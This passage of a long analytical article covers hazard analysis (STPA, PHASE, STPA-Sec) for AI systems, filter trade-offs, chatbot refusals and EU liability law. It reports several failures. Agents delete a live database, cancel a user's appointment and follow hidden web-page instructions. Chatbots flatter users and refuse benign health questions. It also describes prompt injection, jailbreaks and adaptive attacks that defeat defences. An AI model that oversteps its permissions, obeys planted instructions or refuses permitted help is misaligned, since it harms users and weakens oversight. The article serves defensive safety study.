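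| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error | The patient receives doses that the system chooses | Regular meetings with two researchers for more than half a year |
| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image generator | An artist writes the prompts and uses the pictures | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

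Only the image generators were in ordinary use. The hospital was running the sepsis model in the background, without doctors using it, and the insulin system was still a research project. One researcher led all the analyses, then compared the hazards with published work and consulted experts.

The researchers analysed three parts of each system separately, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it in a clinic, and drew a control diagram for each part, nine in all. In one of the insulin diagrams, the learning algorithm sends commands to the pump, the pump doses the patient, and a glucose monitor sends readings back to the algorithm.

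They sorted the losses into three classes. Safety-critical losses are deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses include wasted time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses are other harms to people and groups, such as loss of privacy or autonomy. The list for storyboarding had no safety-critical losses, but it included losses of creativity, diversity and access to the tools. A broad list like this is well suited to analysing harm to benign users, because people can lose confidence in their own judgement without being injured.

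Rismani and colleagues published their version of STPA as a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps, but analysts draw boundaries around work that people control, such as collecting data or choosing filters, instead of around the model.

PHASE also allows a component to change its place in the control structure. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, it is feedback for their decisions. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls the doctors. The researchers drew both versions because the hazards differ.

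Analysts using PHASE look for unsafe control actions by considering malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams. PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes a model's behaviour faster than the safeguards can keep up. This addition is more substantial than the longer list of losses, because Leveson and Thomas had already allowed for losses other than death and damage, while STPA's earlier users mostly analysed machines whose abilities stayed fixed.

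### What a test of the model would miss

In the sepsis case, the model could pass an accuracy audit while babies still came to harm, because the audit wouldn't measure how doctors respond to alarms. A doctor who doesn't understand why an alarm sounded might order the wrong test or trust a false alarm. If the system gives too many alarms, doctors may start to ignore them.

The analysis also found a possible flaw in the data. Late-onset sepsis is hard to distinguish from other conditions in newborns, so doctors often begin treatment on suspicion. Some entries in a baby's record may therefore exist only because a doctor suspected sepsis. A model trained on those entries could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness. It would score well on other records from the same hospital, which contain the same clues, but it would rarely warn doctors before they suspected sepsis themselves.

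The diagram of the insulin system showed no direct way for the patient to send information to the pump or the algorithm. The algorithm receives only the glucose monitor's readings. If the monitor takes readings more or less often than the algorithm was designed for, the algorithm may calculate a dose that suits the patient's earlier condition but not the current one. A simulation that always supplied correct readings wouldn't reveal this problem.

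In the storyboarding case, one team sets the ethical and legal requirements for the image generator and another builds the product. The requirements team may be so overloaded with reviews that it delivers its requirements after the product team has prepared the training data. The product team may then reuse filter settings meant for a different product. The people who build a model also often have no contact with the people who assembled its data, so they can't report problems to them. Each component could pass its own tests despite these gaps.

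Experienced engineers might have thought of many of these hazards without STPA. The hazards are also possible failures rather than observed ones. The storyboarding analysis, for instance, uses interviews and public documents to describe a typical image generator. Rismani and colleagues tried PHASE with students on a graduate course and in workshops, but don't report a company using it on a product before release.

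### The calendar agent and the private appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a calendar-management agent to show how engineers could turn STPA results into rules that software enforces.

In one example, an agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, the user agrees, and the agent's email about the change discloses the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work correctly.

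Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what each values. They define a corresponding loss for each value, ask what behaviour could cause it, and write a requirement to prevent that behaviour. Then they make the requirement precise enough for a computer to check.

| Person | Value | Loss | Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Privacy | Private information leaks | Emails give only essential details of the event unless the user authorises more | An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and no email may contain information private to its recipient |
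| Others at the meeting | Timely communication | News of a change arrives late | The agent promptly tells every attendee about a change | After each change, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee |

The requirement to give "only essential details" still leaves the model to judge what is essential. Under the rule, the title of the medical appointment must be kept from Bob because he isn't attending, so software can block the email without understanding the title. A second language model checking for sensitive text might not recognize that the title is sensitive, or might block harmless emails.

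A program separate from the agent would check each tool call before it runs. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without comment and ask the user about doubtful ones. It would need to limit its questions, because people who see too many confirmation requests stop reading them.

The program also has to identify which information is private. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools attach labels such as "private", "public" or "unsure" to their data. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

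They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. They described the agent's possible steps, the messages it could send and the labels on the data, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence with a leak. With the rules, it found none, but it did find sequences in which the agent safely moved a meeting and notified everyone, so the rules didn't prevent leaks simply by stopping the agent from doing anything.

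This is only a formal model, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the agent's actions. The guarantee covers only the tools and sequences in the model, and a wrong label could let private information through.

The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues specify that information derived from private information is also private. A strict reading would cover the meeting's new time, because the agent chose it to avoid the medical appointment. The agent would then have to tell Bob about the change without telling him the new time. The Alloy model includes steps in which a user approves the release of information. These could resolve the conflict, but designers have to decide when the agent should ask. A simpler policy that blocked all emails once the agent had read the calendar would prevent the leak, but it would also block necessary notices.

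Rules of this kind work when an AI system causes harm by using a tool. Software can check who will receive an email, but it can't as easily check whether a chatbot has agreed with someone too often.

### Where generative models strain the method

Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because it has a single job. They argue that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their scope is too wide for anyone to easily state precise requirements.

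Rismani and colleagues had the same problem with image generators. "Use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed the case to a filmmaker making a storyboard for a client. If a picture in the video is misleading, the filmmaker can change the prompt, the safety filter may block it, or someone can decide not to publish it.

This makes the analysis manageable but leaves out everyone who uses the generator for something else. Chatbots are also harder to analyze because one person may move between uses, like the participant in Moore and colleagues' study who went from writing fiction to believing that the chatbot was sentient. An analysis of creative writing might stop before the delusion, and one of companionship might leave out how it began. Rismani and colleagues reply that the parts of a system share control actions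 and feedback, so analysts can follow a hazard from one part to another. That is convincing for stages of development, but analysts can't follow a hazard into a use that nobody listed.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, widened the analysis instead. They studied a chatbot that recommends walking trails and listed 20 groups with a stake in it, from users to local businesses. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 145 losses (PHASE advises listing no more than ten) and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One hazard was that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. They designed controls for three of the 50. A wide analysis leaves less out, but analysts still have to choose which hazards to address.

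People also disagree about what counts as a loss and which losses matter most. A product team might restrict an image generator to protect the company's reputation, at the expense of an artist's creative freedom. Under PHASE, analysts are supposed to consult the people affected, regulations and published lists of harms. Rismani and colleagues accept that this can't force anyone to be thorough, but they argue that a written list at least makes omissions visible and open to challenge. If a company keeps its analysis private, however, only insiders can challenge it.

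Kroll and colleagues ask whether the language of safety engineering can adequately describe social and ethical harm, and leave the question open. The term "loss of autonomy" conveys little about someone who no longer makes a decision without asking a chatbot. PHASE has a related limitation, which its creators acknowledge. Analysts who describe every relationship as control and feedback may miss shared decisions and social influence. They can diagram a woman consulting a chatbot every night, but they need psychologists and studies of real users to explain why she finds this easier than calling a friend.

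Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn from examples. Engineers could find the instruction that shut down the Mars Polar Lander's engines by reading its software, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter people isn't written in its code that way. Developers told Rismani and colleagues that they had limited insight into what their models had learned, and little control over it. This is why PHASE concentrates on data, tests and filters. Analysts can use it to predict that rewarding a model for pleasing its users may produce flattery, but they need to test the model to find out whether it did.

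The model may also change after the analysis. PHASE calls for analysts to update their work, especially when the control diagram changes. But retraining can alter a model's behaviour without changing the diagram, so a change in test results should also prompt a review. None of the three case studies followed a system through a later update.

Repeating the analysis after each major update might not be very expensive for a large company. The storyboarding case took 30 to 36 hours, with 10 to 12 hours for each of its three parts. Repeating it for five major updates in a year, as many as OpenAI made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, would take 150 to 180 hours. A full analysis would take longer, because this one was only a demonstration and the figure excludes the interviews.

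The home user is perhaps the hardest controller to deal with. Pilots train for years and work under supervision, but someone who asks a chatbot about a sore back has no such training or supervision. PHASE accurately describes this as a mismatch between the user's process model and what the system can do, but the description doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot company can't put its users through training.

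It can change the product instead. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle of factory design that if an operator's action is essential to safety, the machine should require it before work can continue. A chatbot could follow this principle by not naming a painkiller until the man with the sore back has said what else he is taking. He might still forget to mention the blood thinner, or answer "nothing" to save time.

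### Whether to count failures

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson regards the probability of an accident as unknowable, and the difficulty of modelling it was one motivation for developing STAMP.

Her distrust is reasonable for rare accidents. If n independent trials produce no accident, the highest accident rate p still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies (1−p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. An airline would therefore need about 30 million flights without a crash to show that crashes happen on fewer than one flight in 10 million. Its aircraft, crews and routes would change long before then.

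The hypothetical chatbot from the discussion of threat modelling has 20 million conversations a day, so it would reach 30 million in a day and a half. If it missed a dangerous drug interaction in one of every 100,000 conversations, 10 million conversations would contain about 100 such failures. The count would usually fall between 80 and 120, so a company could estimate the rate to within about 20%, provided that experts recognised the failures.

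Estimating the rate of more common failures takes much smaller samples. Draelos and colleagues needed only 222 questions per chatbot to estimate how often its answers were unsafe. Companies can therefore estimate the probability of mistakes in single answers, and one that ignored it would lose a useful guide to which hazards to fix first.

Leveson's objection remains stronger for dependence, because one person's conversations are not independent trials. A rate measured before an update may also be wrong afterwards. Kroll and colleagues add that a lack of observed problems doesn't prove that there are none.

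Some software companies already plan for a certain amount of failure. Their site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, agree with managers in advance on an "error budget". For example, if a service is meant to work 99.9 per cent of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. When a service exceeds its budget, the company may delay new features. Managers can often override the limit, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult and require a written review.

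A chatbot company could set a similar limit for unsafe medical answers and delay or withdraw an update that exceeded it. In the GPT-4o case, a measured breach of a limit agreed beforehand would have been harder to dismiss than the experts' unease.

Kroll and colleagues stress that an error budget accepts some failures, whereas systems safety aims to avoid defined losses altogether. Few companies would want to publish an acceptable number of injured users, but not naming a number doesn't mean that none will be injured.

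Incentives are a more serious obstacle. Downtime damages a company's reputation, so managers have a commercial reason to respect the budget. But a user who depends on a chatbot may be a loyal customer, so the company may profit from the harm. Where a company's interests conflict with safety, Kroll and colleagues expect it to commit to a limit only under regulation or other outside pressure.

### How STPA compares with other methods

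No published study seems to compare STPA with red teaming on the same AI system, whether in cost, coverage or harm prevented. Kroll and colleagues treat it as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness in other fields carries over to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explores the method's use by leading AI developers and recommends further work on its costs and benefits.

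*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest comparison, applying both STPA and FMEA, the older method for analysing failures of components or steps, to the same image generator. Each method took 10 to 12 hours per stage. For preparing the training data, FMEA produced 22 possible failures and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For combining several models into a product, the totals were 14 and 16 respectively.

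Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, including those used mainly by particular social groups. The generator might then respond incorrectly to the words that artists from those groups use. Only STPA identified late or missing communication between teams as a problem.

That difference may be partly due to how the researchers set up the analyses. For the data stage, they applied FMEA to six filtering steps, while the STPA diagram included the teams that set the requirements. An FMEA analyst who listed "deliver the requirements" as a step could have found the same delay. But STPA makes such an omission less likely, because analysts have to include the people who control the process in the diagram.

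FMEA is more useful than STPA when a team has to set priorities, because it ranks failures and STPA does not. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. The ranking is only as good as their estimates.

The comparison can't show which method is better at preventing harm. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

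An older experiment, which didn't involve AI, tested the methods separately. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft.

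| Method | Share of all the safety requirements listed | Share of types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA but produced 36 per cent more requirements, or slightly more per minute. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they compare the lengths of the lists and don't show how much the lists overlapped. The results also rest on only three group reports per method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. Nobody tested whether a system built to meet the longer list of requirements would have fewer accidents.

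The resources STPA requires still discourage developers from using it. Hong and colleagues report that software teams often lack the time and expertise, and they propose using language models to help. GPT-4o worked through all the losses for the trail chatbot in a few minutes for less than $2. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, also consider resources the main constraint on STPA. Their software creates an entry for every combination of a control action and one of four types of unsafe action, so a system with six control actions would have 24 entries. A language model has to complete each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five companies, the software listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

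A longer list isn't necessarily better. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without human help. Neither chatbot considered the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers. Current models may do better, but Tetteh and colleagues warn that the software around a model can introduce its own errors, such as a citation to a safety standard that doesn't exist.

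People also have to judge whether a proposed control would work. Hong and colleagues planned a dashboard for monitoring the trail chatbot, then used the later steps of STPA to examine the plan. They realised that it didn't ensure anyone would check the dashboard regularly, notice a problem or keep paying attention after too many alerts.

Adding a control for every hazard could make a system less safe. Kroll and colleagues describe a long dispute between the sociologist Charles Perrow and researchers who study unusually reliable organisations over whether extra controls reduce risk or just add complexity. They side with Leveson, who holds that new controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and check them against it. But they warn that the more detailed such a model becomes, the more easily people will mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

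Leveson thinks the best outcome is a redesign that removes the hazard, which can also make the system simpler. Doshi and colleagues suggest such a redesign for the calendar agent, in which the software hides every event unrelated to the meeting before the agent writes to Bob. The agent then could not mention the medical appointment.

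## Methods that treat malicious and accidental causes together

Hiding unrelated events from the calendar agent would also hinder a stranger whose meeting invitation contained hidden text asking the agent to list the user's other appointments. Because one redesign can often prevent both an accident and an attack, some safety engineers want to analyse the two together. The main difficulty is that attackers, unlike accidents, react to defences.

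### Starting from the loss

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue that safety and security specialists face the same basic problem of preventing losses. If a confused agent or a thief deletes a car-rental company's bookings, customers are stranded at the counter either way. Young and Leveson focus on the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, which the threat then exploits, whereas security analysts usually treat the threat as the cause of a loss. At PocketOS, the vulnerable state was that any person or program holding one token could delete live data immediately.

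Starting from unacceptable losses rather than from possible attackers has practical advantages. A company can redesign its own systems, but it can't choose its attackers and often doesn't know who they are. It might have hundreds of possible attackers, while its list of unacceptable losses fits on a page. A team that prepares for a foreign intelligence agency may also overlook a resentful employee who already has a password.

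An accident and an attack may cause the same initial loss but lead to different losses afterward. An agent that deletes one company's database by mistake won't look for another company with the same weakness, but an attacker might, and might also demand a ransom. Analysts can therefore start with the same list of losses for both, but they can't assume that accidents and attacks will happen equally often or do equal damage.

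### STPA-Sec step by step

Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate causes. In an invented example based partly on the PocketOS accident, a booking company uses a coding agent to maintain its software.

The first three steps are the same as in STPA. The analysts name a loss (customers can't access their bookings) and a hazard, which security engineers would call a vulnerability (the company can't restore live data after a deletion). They draw the control structure, in which engineers instruct the agent, the agent sends commands to a hosting company, and the host sends back results and warnings. They then write down an unsafe control action (the agent deletes the live database while customers still need it).

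The fourth step differs in that the analysts ask how somebody could deliberately cause this loss, as well as how it could happen by accident.

| Flaw | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a false process model | An old file wrongly describes the live database as a test copy | Someone edits the file to mislead the agent |
| The host obeys anyone with the token | An engineer runs a clean-up program with the wrong token | A thief steals the token and sends the command |
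| Nobody sees the host's warning | The warning goes to a former employee's address | An intruder deletes the warning from the inbox |

Attackers have exploited false process models in real systems. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while misreporting how they were running.

The analysts then look for constraints that deal with both causes of a flaw. Slides by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) list three ways to enforce a constraint. For the booking company, these could be design (a delay before any deletion takes effect), procedure (a second engineer must approve it) and social controls (an insurer charges more if there is no delay).

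Some attacks depend on details that the control diagram leaves out. The diagram for PocketOS would have shown commands going from the agent to the host, but probably not the powerful token in an unrelated file. Okamoto and Okano, writing for Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, say that security analysis often needs such detail and that analysts should check whether the diagram is sufficient. They describe an extension, STPA-SafeSec, that analyzes safety and vulnerabilities together. Slides from the engineering society INCOSE (2021) describe a version of STPA-Sec that moves from a conceptual analysis to the system's architecture and then its design. Analysts can start while the product is still a concept and add details as engineers settle them.

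### A war game with a drone swarm

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (March 2026), Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute reported a trial of STPA-Sec on a system containing AI. They kept red teaming's central practice of adopting the attacker's point of view, but named two deficiencies in the red teaming of generative AI. Testers concentrate on the model instead of the whole system, and they don't connect their attacks to real-world harm. For instance, a team might report that a third of its jailbreaks worked but not consider what anyone could do with the replies.

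In the war game, a swarm of drones guarded the perimeter of a base. A single human operator told an AI agent what the swarm should do, the agent directed the drones, and a vision model looked for intruders. The defenders, called Blue, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections.

The attackers, called Red, used a modified version of the method. They didn't know how Blue had built the system, so they worked out what any such system would have to do: plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable and on its route, and recognise anything worth reporting. Blue's design turned out to include all five functions. Red then asked how to make these functions go wrong.

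Both teams listed the same four losses, but in different orders. Blue began with death or injury and ended with the loss of sensitive information, which Red put first. The teams also identified most of the same hazards, although Blue missed the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful. Three of the attacks were meant to stop a drone from raising the alarm about an intruder:

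- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops. This failed because Blue identified its own troops by machine-readable tags.
- Intruders wear printed patterns designed to confuse the vision model. Blue had considered defences, but only practical testing could show whether they would work.
- Intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate. This succeeded because Blue had no protection against it.

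Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The defenders anticipated nearly half of Red's attacks but missed the rest, which is a good reason to bring in an adversary even after a careful analysis. No third team used ordinary red teaming on the same design, so we can't tell from the exercise whether STPA-Sec found more than the usual methods would have. The teams seem to have judged at least some of the outcomes by argument, without flying any drones.

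Several of Red's attacks exploit failures that could also happen by accident. A drone's battery may run flat, bad weather may cause a collision, and too many alerts may overwhelm a single operator. Blue could find and fix these weaknesses without imagining an enemy. But an analysis limited to accidents would probably miss the attack in which someone wears a pattern designed to fool a vision model, because that wouldn't happen by accident.

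### How attackers change the problem

A control that works against accidents can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose the booking company adopts a 48-hour delay on deletions, as Railway did after the PocketOS accident. If the agent makes the same mistake again, the engineers have two days to notice. A thief who has read about the delay could send the delete command at the start of a long holiday. He could also avoid the delay by slowly corrupting the database until the backups contain only bad copies.

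Adding a second control may help less against attackers than against accidents. If two independent checks each miss one accidental deletion in 100, together they miss only one in 10,000, but an attacker who finds a command that gets past both can use it every time.

Defences for language models often fail in this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

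Some controls are much less vulnerable than others to attackers who adapt. An attacker can keep rewording a message to get past a filter that judges whether it looks harmful. But he can't use an access token without delete permission to delete a database, however he words his request, although he may look for a different token. Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) describes the current best practice for agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. It applies this to ordinary use as well as attacks, because models are unpredictable in both. Young and Leveson's approach is most convincing for controls that limit damage in this way, because they don't require anyone to guess the user's intentions.

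Security practice also includes ways to share what people learn. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the people affected agree on when to publish it, ideally after a fix. Security teams share intelligence about attackers' methods. STPA and CAST are methods of analysis and include no such channels, although some industries have their own, such as aviation's confidential reporting schemes.

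AI complicates disclosure because many flaws have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such flaws as classes, recording each exploit separately, and allowing more time and coordination before publication. They also advise designing products so that their security doesn't depend on a perfectly secure model.

Secrecy makes less sense for harm to benign users. Publishing a new jailbreak helps people who want to use it, while reporting that chatbots have recommended water for young babies warns parents. Qi and colleagues describe a similar difference in nuclear cooperation, where the United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology because security details could expose weaknesses in its own systems. A reporting scheme for AI could therefore use the procedures that security teams use to receive and track reports, but publish reports of bad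 advice sooner than reports of working attacks.

### Why Qi and colleagues want both

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that managing the risks of AI requires both safety and security. One of their main examples is alignment training, in which developers fine-tune a model to follow human values and refuse harmful requests. They say that this training reduced accidental harm but that attackers could easily bypass it with jailbreaks.

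This is partly because developers train these models by collecting examples of requests that the model should refuse and making it less likely to comply with them. This works well for similar requests from people who aren't trying to get round the refusal, but an attacker looks for a request unlike any of the examples.

Qi and colleagues object when people cite jailbreaks as proof that alignment training is worthless. They want each measure assessed separately with and without an adversary. Separate assessments also prevent the opposite mistake of citing a company's good record with ordinary users as evidence that its product can withstand attack. Qi and colleagues add that security is often a precondition for safety, because an attacker who disables a safeguard can expose everyone it protected.

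The gap remains more than two years later. Rescorla considers safeguards "modestly effective" for models that companies run on their own computers, and describes a continuing arms race between attack and defence. Skilled users can avoid these safeguards altogether by running a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public.

The growing use of agents has made a strict division between safety and security harder to maintain. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, use "safety" to mean protection against unacceptable outcomes from any cause, and treat security as part of it. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work. In another, an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to transfer money,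 and follows it. Both users are harmed because the agent was able to act on a misinterpretation or a malicious instruction.

Testing is less balanced than the definition, which covers every user. Ghosh and colleagues, from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, published records of 10,796 runs of a research assistant. They describe only 400 of these, less than 4 per cent, as benign. The rest come from experiments with attacks, some with defences in place and some without. A company that adopts the definition could therefore still learn mostly about attackers from its tests.

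### When a stricter filter harms the wrong people

Safety and security measures sometimes work against each other. Many trains and power plants automatically stop when something seems wrong, which is usually the safest response to a fault, but this means an attacker can disrupt service by faking a fault. Qi and colleagues give an example from machine learning, where training a model on hostile inputs to make it harder to fool often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

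Chatbot filters create the same conflict. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 100,000 questions a day about dangerous doses of medicines. One hundred come from people who want to poison somebody and who lie about their reasons. The rest come from nurses, parents whose child has swallowed tablets, patients worried about a double dose, and some people thinking about harming themselves. The company can choose between a lenient filter and a strict one.

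| Who is asking | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers | Refuses 60, answers 40 | Refuses 90, answers 10 |
| 99,900 benign users | Refuses 999, answers 98,901 | Refuses 4,995, answers 94,905 |

The strict filter stops 30 more attackers but refuses 3,996 more benign users, or about 133 for each additional attacker stopped. Although it refuses only 5 per cent of benign users, they account for about 98 per cent of its refusals because they far outnumber attackers.

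The strict filter may still be better. It is better when 30 × H is greater than 3,996 × c, where H is the average harm prevented by refusing an attacker and c is the average harm done by refusing a benign user. H must therefore be more than about 133 times c. That could easily be true if the answer would help someone commit murder and most benign users could phone a pharmacist, but it would be false if the attacker could find the same answer on the packet. The average c hides differences among benign users, since a refusal may mildly annoy a nurse but delay a frightened parent.

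The table assumes that everybody asks once. Suppose instead that each attacker rewords the question up to 50 times, and each try has the same independent chance of getting through. Even the strict filter would then be expected to stop fewer than one of the 100 attackers (0.9^50 is about 0.005). The company would have gained almost nothing by refusing benign users, most of whom might have given up after the first attempt.

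A limit on retries restores much of the strict filter's advantage. If the company closes an account after five refusals, the strict filter stops about 59 of 100 attackers (0.9^5) and the lenient one about eight (0.6^5), provided that attackers don't open new accounts. But Rescorla points out that systems sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives ordinary users a reason to try again. A worried parent who keeps rewording the question would also lose the account after the fifth refusal.

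For a user who is thinking about suicide, both responses in the table may be failures. The dosage could be lethal, and a bare refusal leaves the user alone with the same thoughts. Analysts using STPA-Sec can include this case because a refusal is a control action, and it can be unsafe if the model offers no other help or ends the conversation too soon.

### How people experience refusals

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call the distress caused by a sudden refusal "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which can leave a patient feeling abandoned. The comparison is plausible, but the paper does not measure this distress. Its main example is an anonymous post by a user who felt understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation.

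In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal.

Some refusals came from misunderstandings. One man remarked that one drink now made him more tired than it did when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to speak to a doctor. He said afterwards that he no longer felt it was on his side, and he worried about what would happen to the information he had shared. When another user asked about a prayer, the chatbot said it couldn't break curses.

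One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT refused him and told him to seek help, but he later decided that it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Another user turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, which suggests that a refusal can simply move a conversation to another company's product.

The survey's averages are less alarming than some of the interviews. Participants rated refusal scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. Across both groups, participants expected refusals to be slightly harmful in the short term (3.49) and about neutral in the long term (4.07). Tang and colleagues took their scenarios mainly from news stories and online complaints, which over-represent bad experiences, and relied on volunteers in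 the United States, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often refusals harm people in general.

The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, because they considered an unpredictable reply too risky in a crisis. But one warned that a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". When the professionals objected to a refusal, it was often because of how it was delivered. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) similarly found that models sometimes refuse requests related to self-harm on moral grounds, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

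Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot explain its limits before a crisis arises. When it has to refuse, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the rule in plain language and offer a choice, such as writing to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. They haven't tested this. Kinder refusals may also have risks. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which developed refusals informed by psychology, warns that such refusals could give false reassurance or make a chatbot seem more competent as a therapist than it is. That could strengthen the attachment of someone who already depends on a chatbot.

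Several of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask what a user meant before refusing. One professional described how clinicians assess suicide risk in stages, asking whether someone has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has attempted suicide before. Questions like these could help a chatbot distinguish a worried parent from someone in immediate danger. They would do little to expose someone planning to poison another person, who could give the same answers as the parent, so the company would still have to decide which details to withhold from everyone.

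## Who answers for foreseeable misuse

A chatbot company's terms of service, its contract with users, state which uses it permits. When a user breaks those terms and gets hurt, responsibility depends on the standard a court applies, because product-safety law also holds companies responsible for some uses they did not permit but could have foreseen. The contract and product-safety law conflict when a distressed user rewords a question about self-harm after a refusal. That user has broken the terms, but any chatbot company can foresee that some people will do this.

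### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it covers accidental misuse and can also cover deliberate rule-breaking that the provider could have expected.

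Providers can't redefine a system's intended purpose after an accident, because their advertisements and instructions both help define it. A company that promotes a chatbot for health questions would struggle to describe a question about back pain as misuse.

The concept also appears outside safety law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online, has an almost identical definition. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies a similar test to professional products that later reach consumers, because these products could be dangerous under reasonably foreseeable conditions.

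The main duty is in Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse alongside those of intended use, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Providers must also describe these risks in the instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. For example, a company that sells software for ranking emergency patients would have to plan for a tired nurse who accepts every recommendation.

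These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, education and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, the duties won't cover most conversations with a general chatbot, which isn't normally a high-risk system. Article 9 wouldn't protect the woman who confided in a chatbot after quarrelling with her sister. The Act separately bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, whether distorting people's behaviour was the company's aim or only the effect. But if flattery emerged by accident in training, a company could argue that it didn't choose to use flattery as a technique.

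### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act requires companies to take certain precautions, while product liability law determines who pays when a product hurts someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Member states must write it into national law by that date.

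Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one covers stand-alone software, online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the maker was careless.

The table gives the rules in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) that matter most for benign users.

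| Rule | Possible effect |
|---|---|
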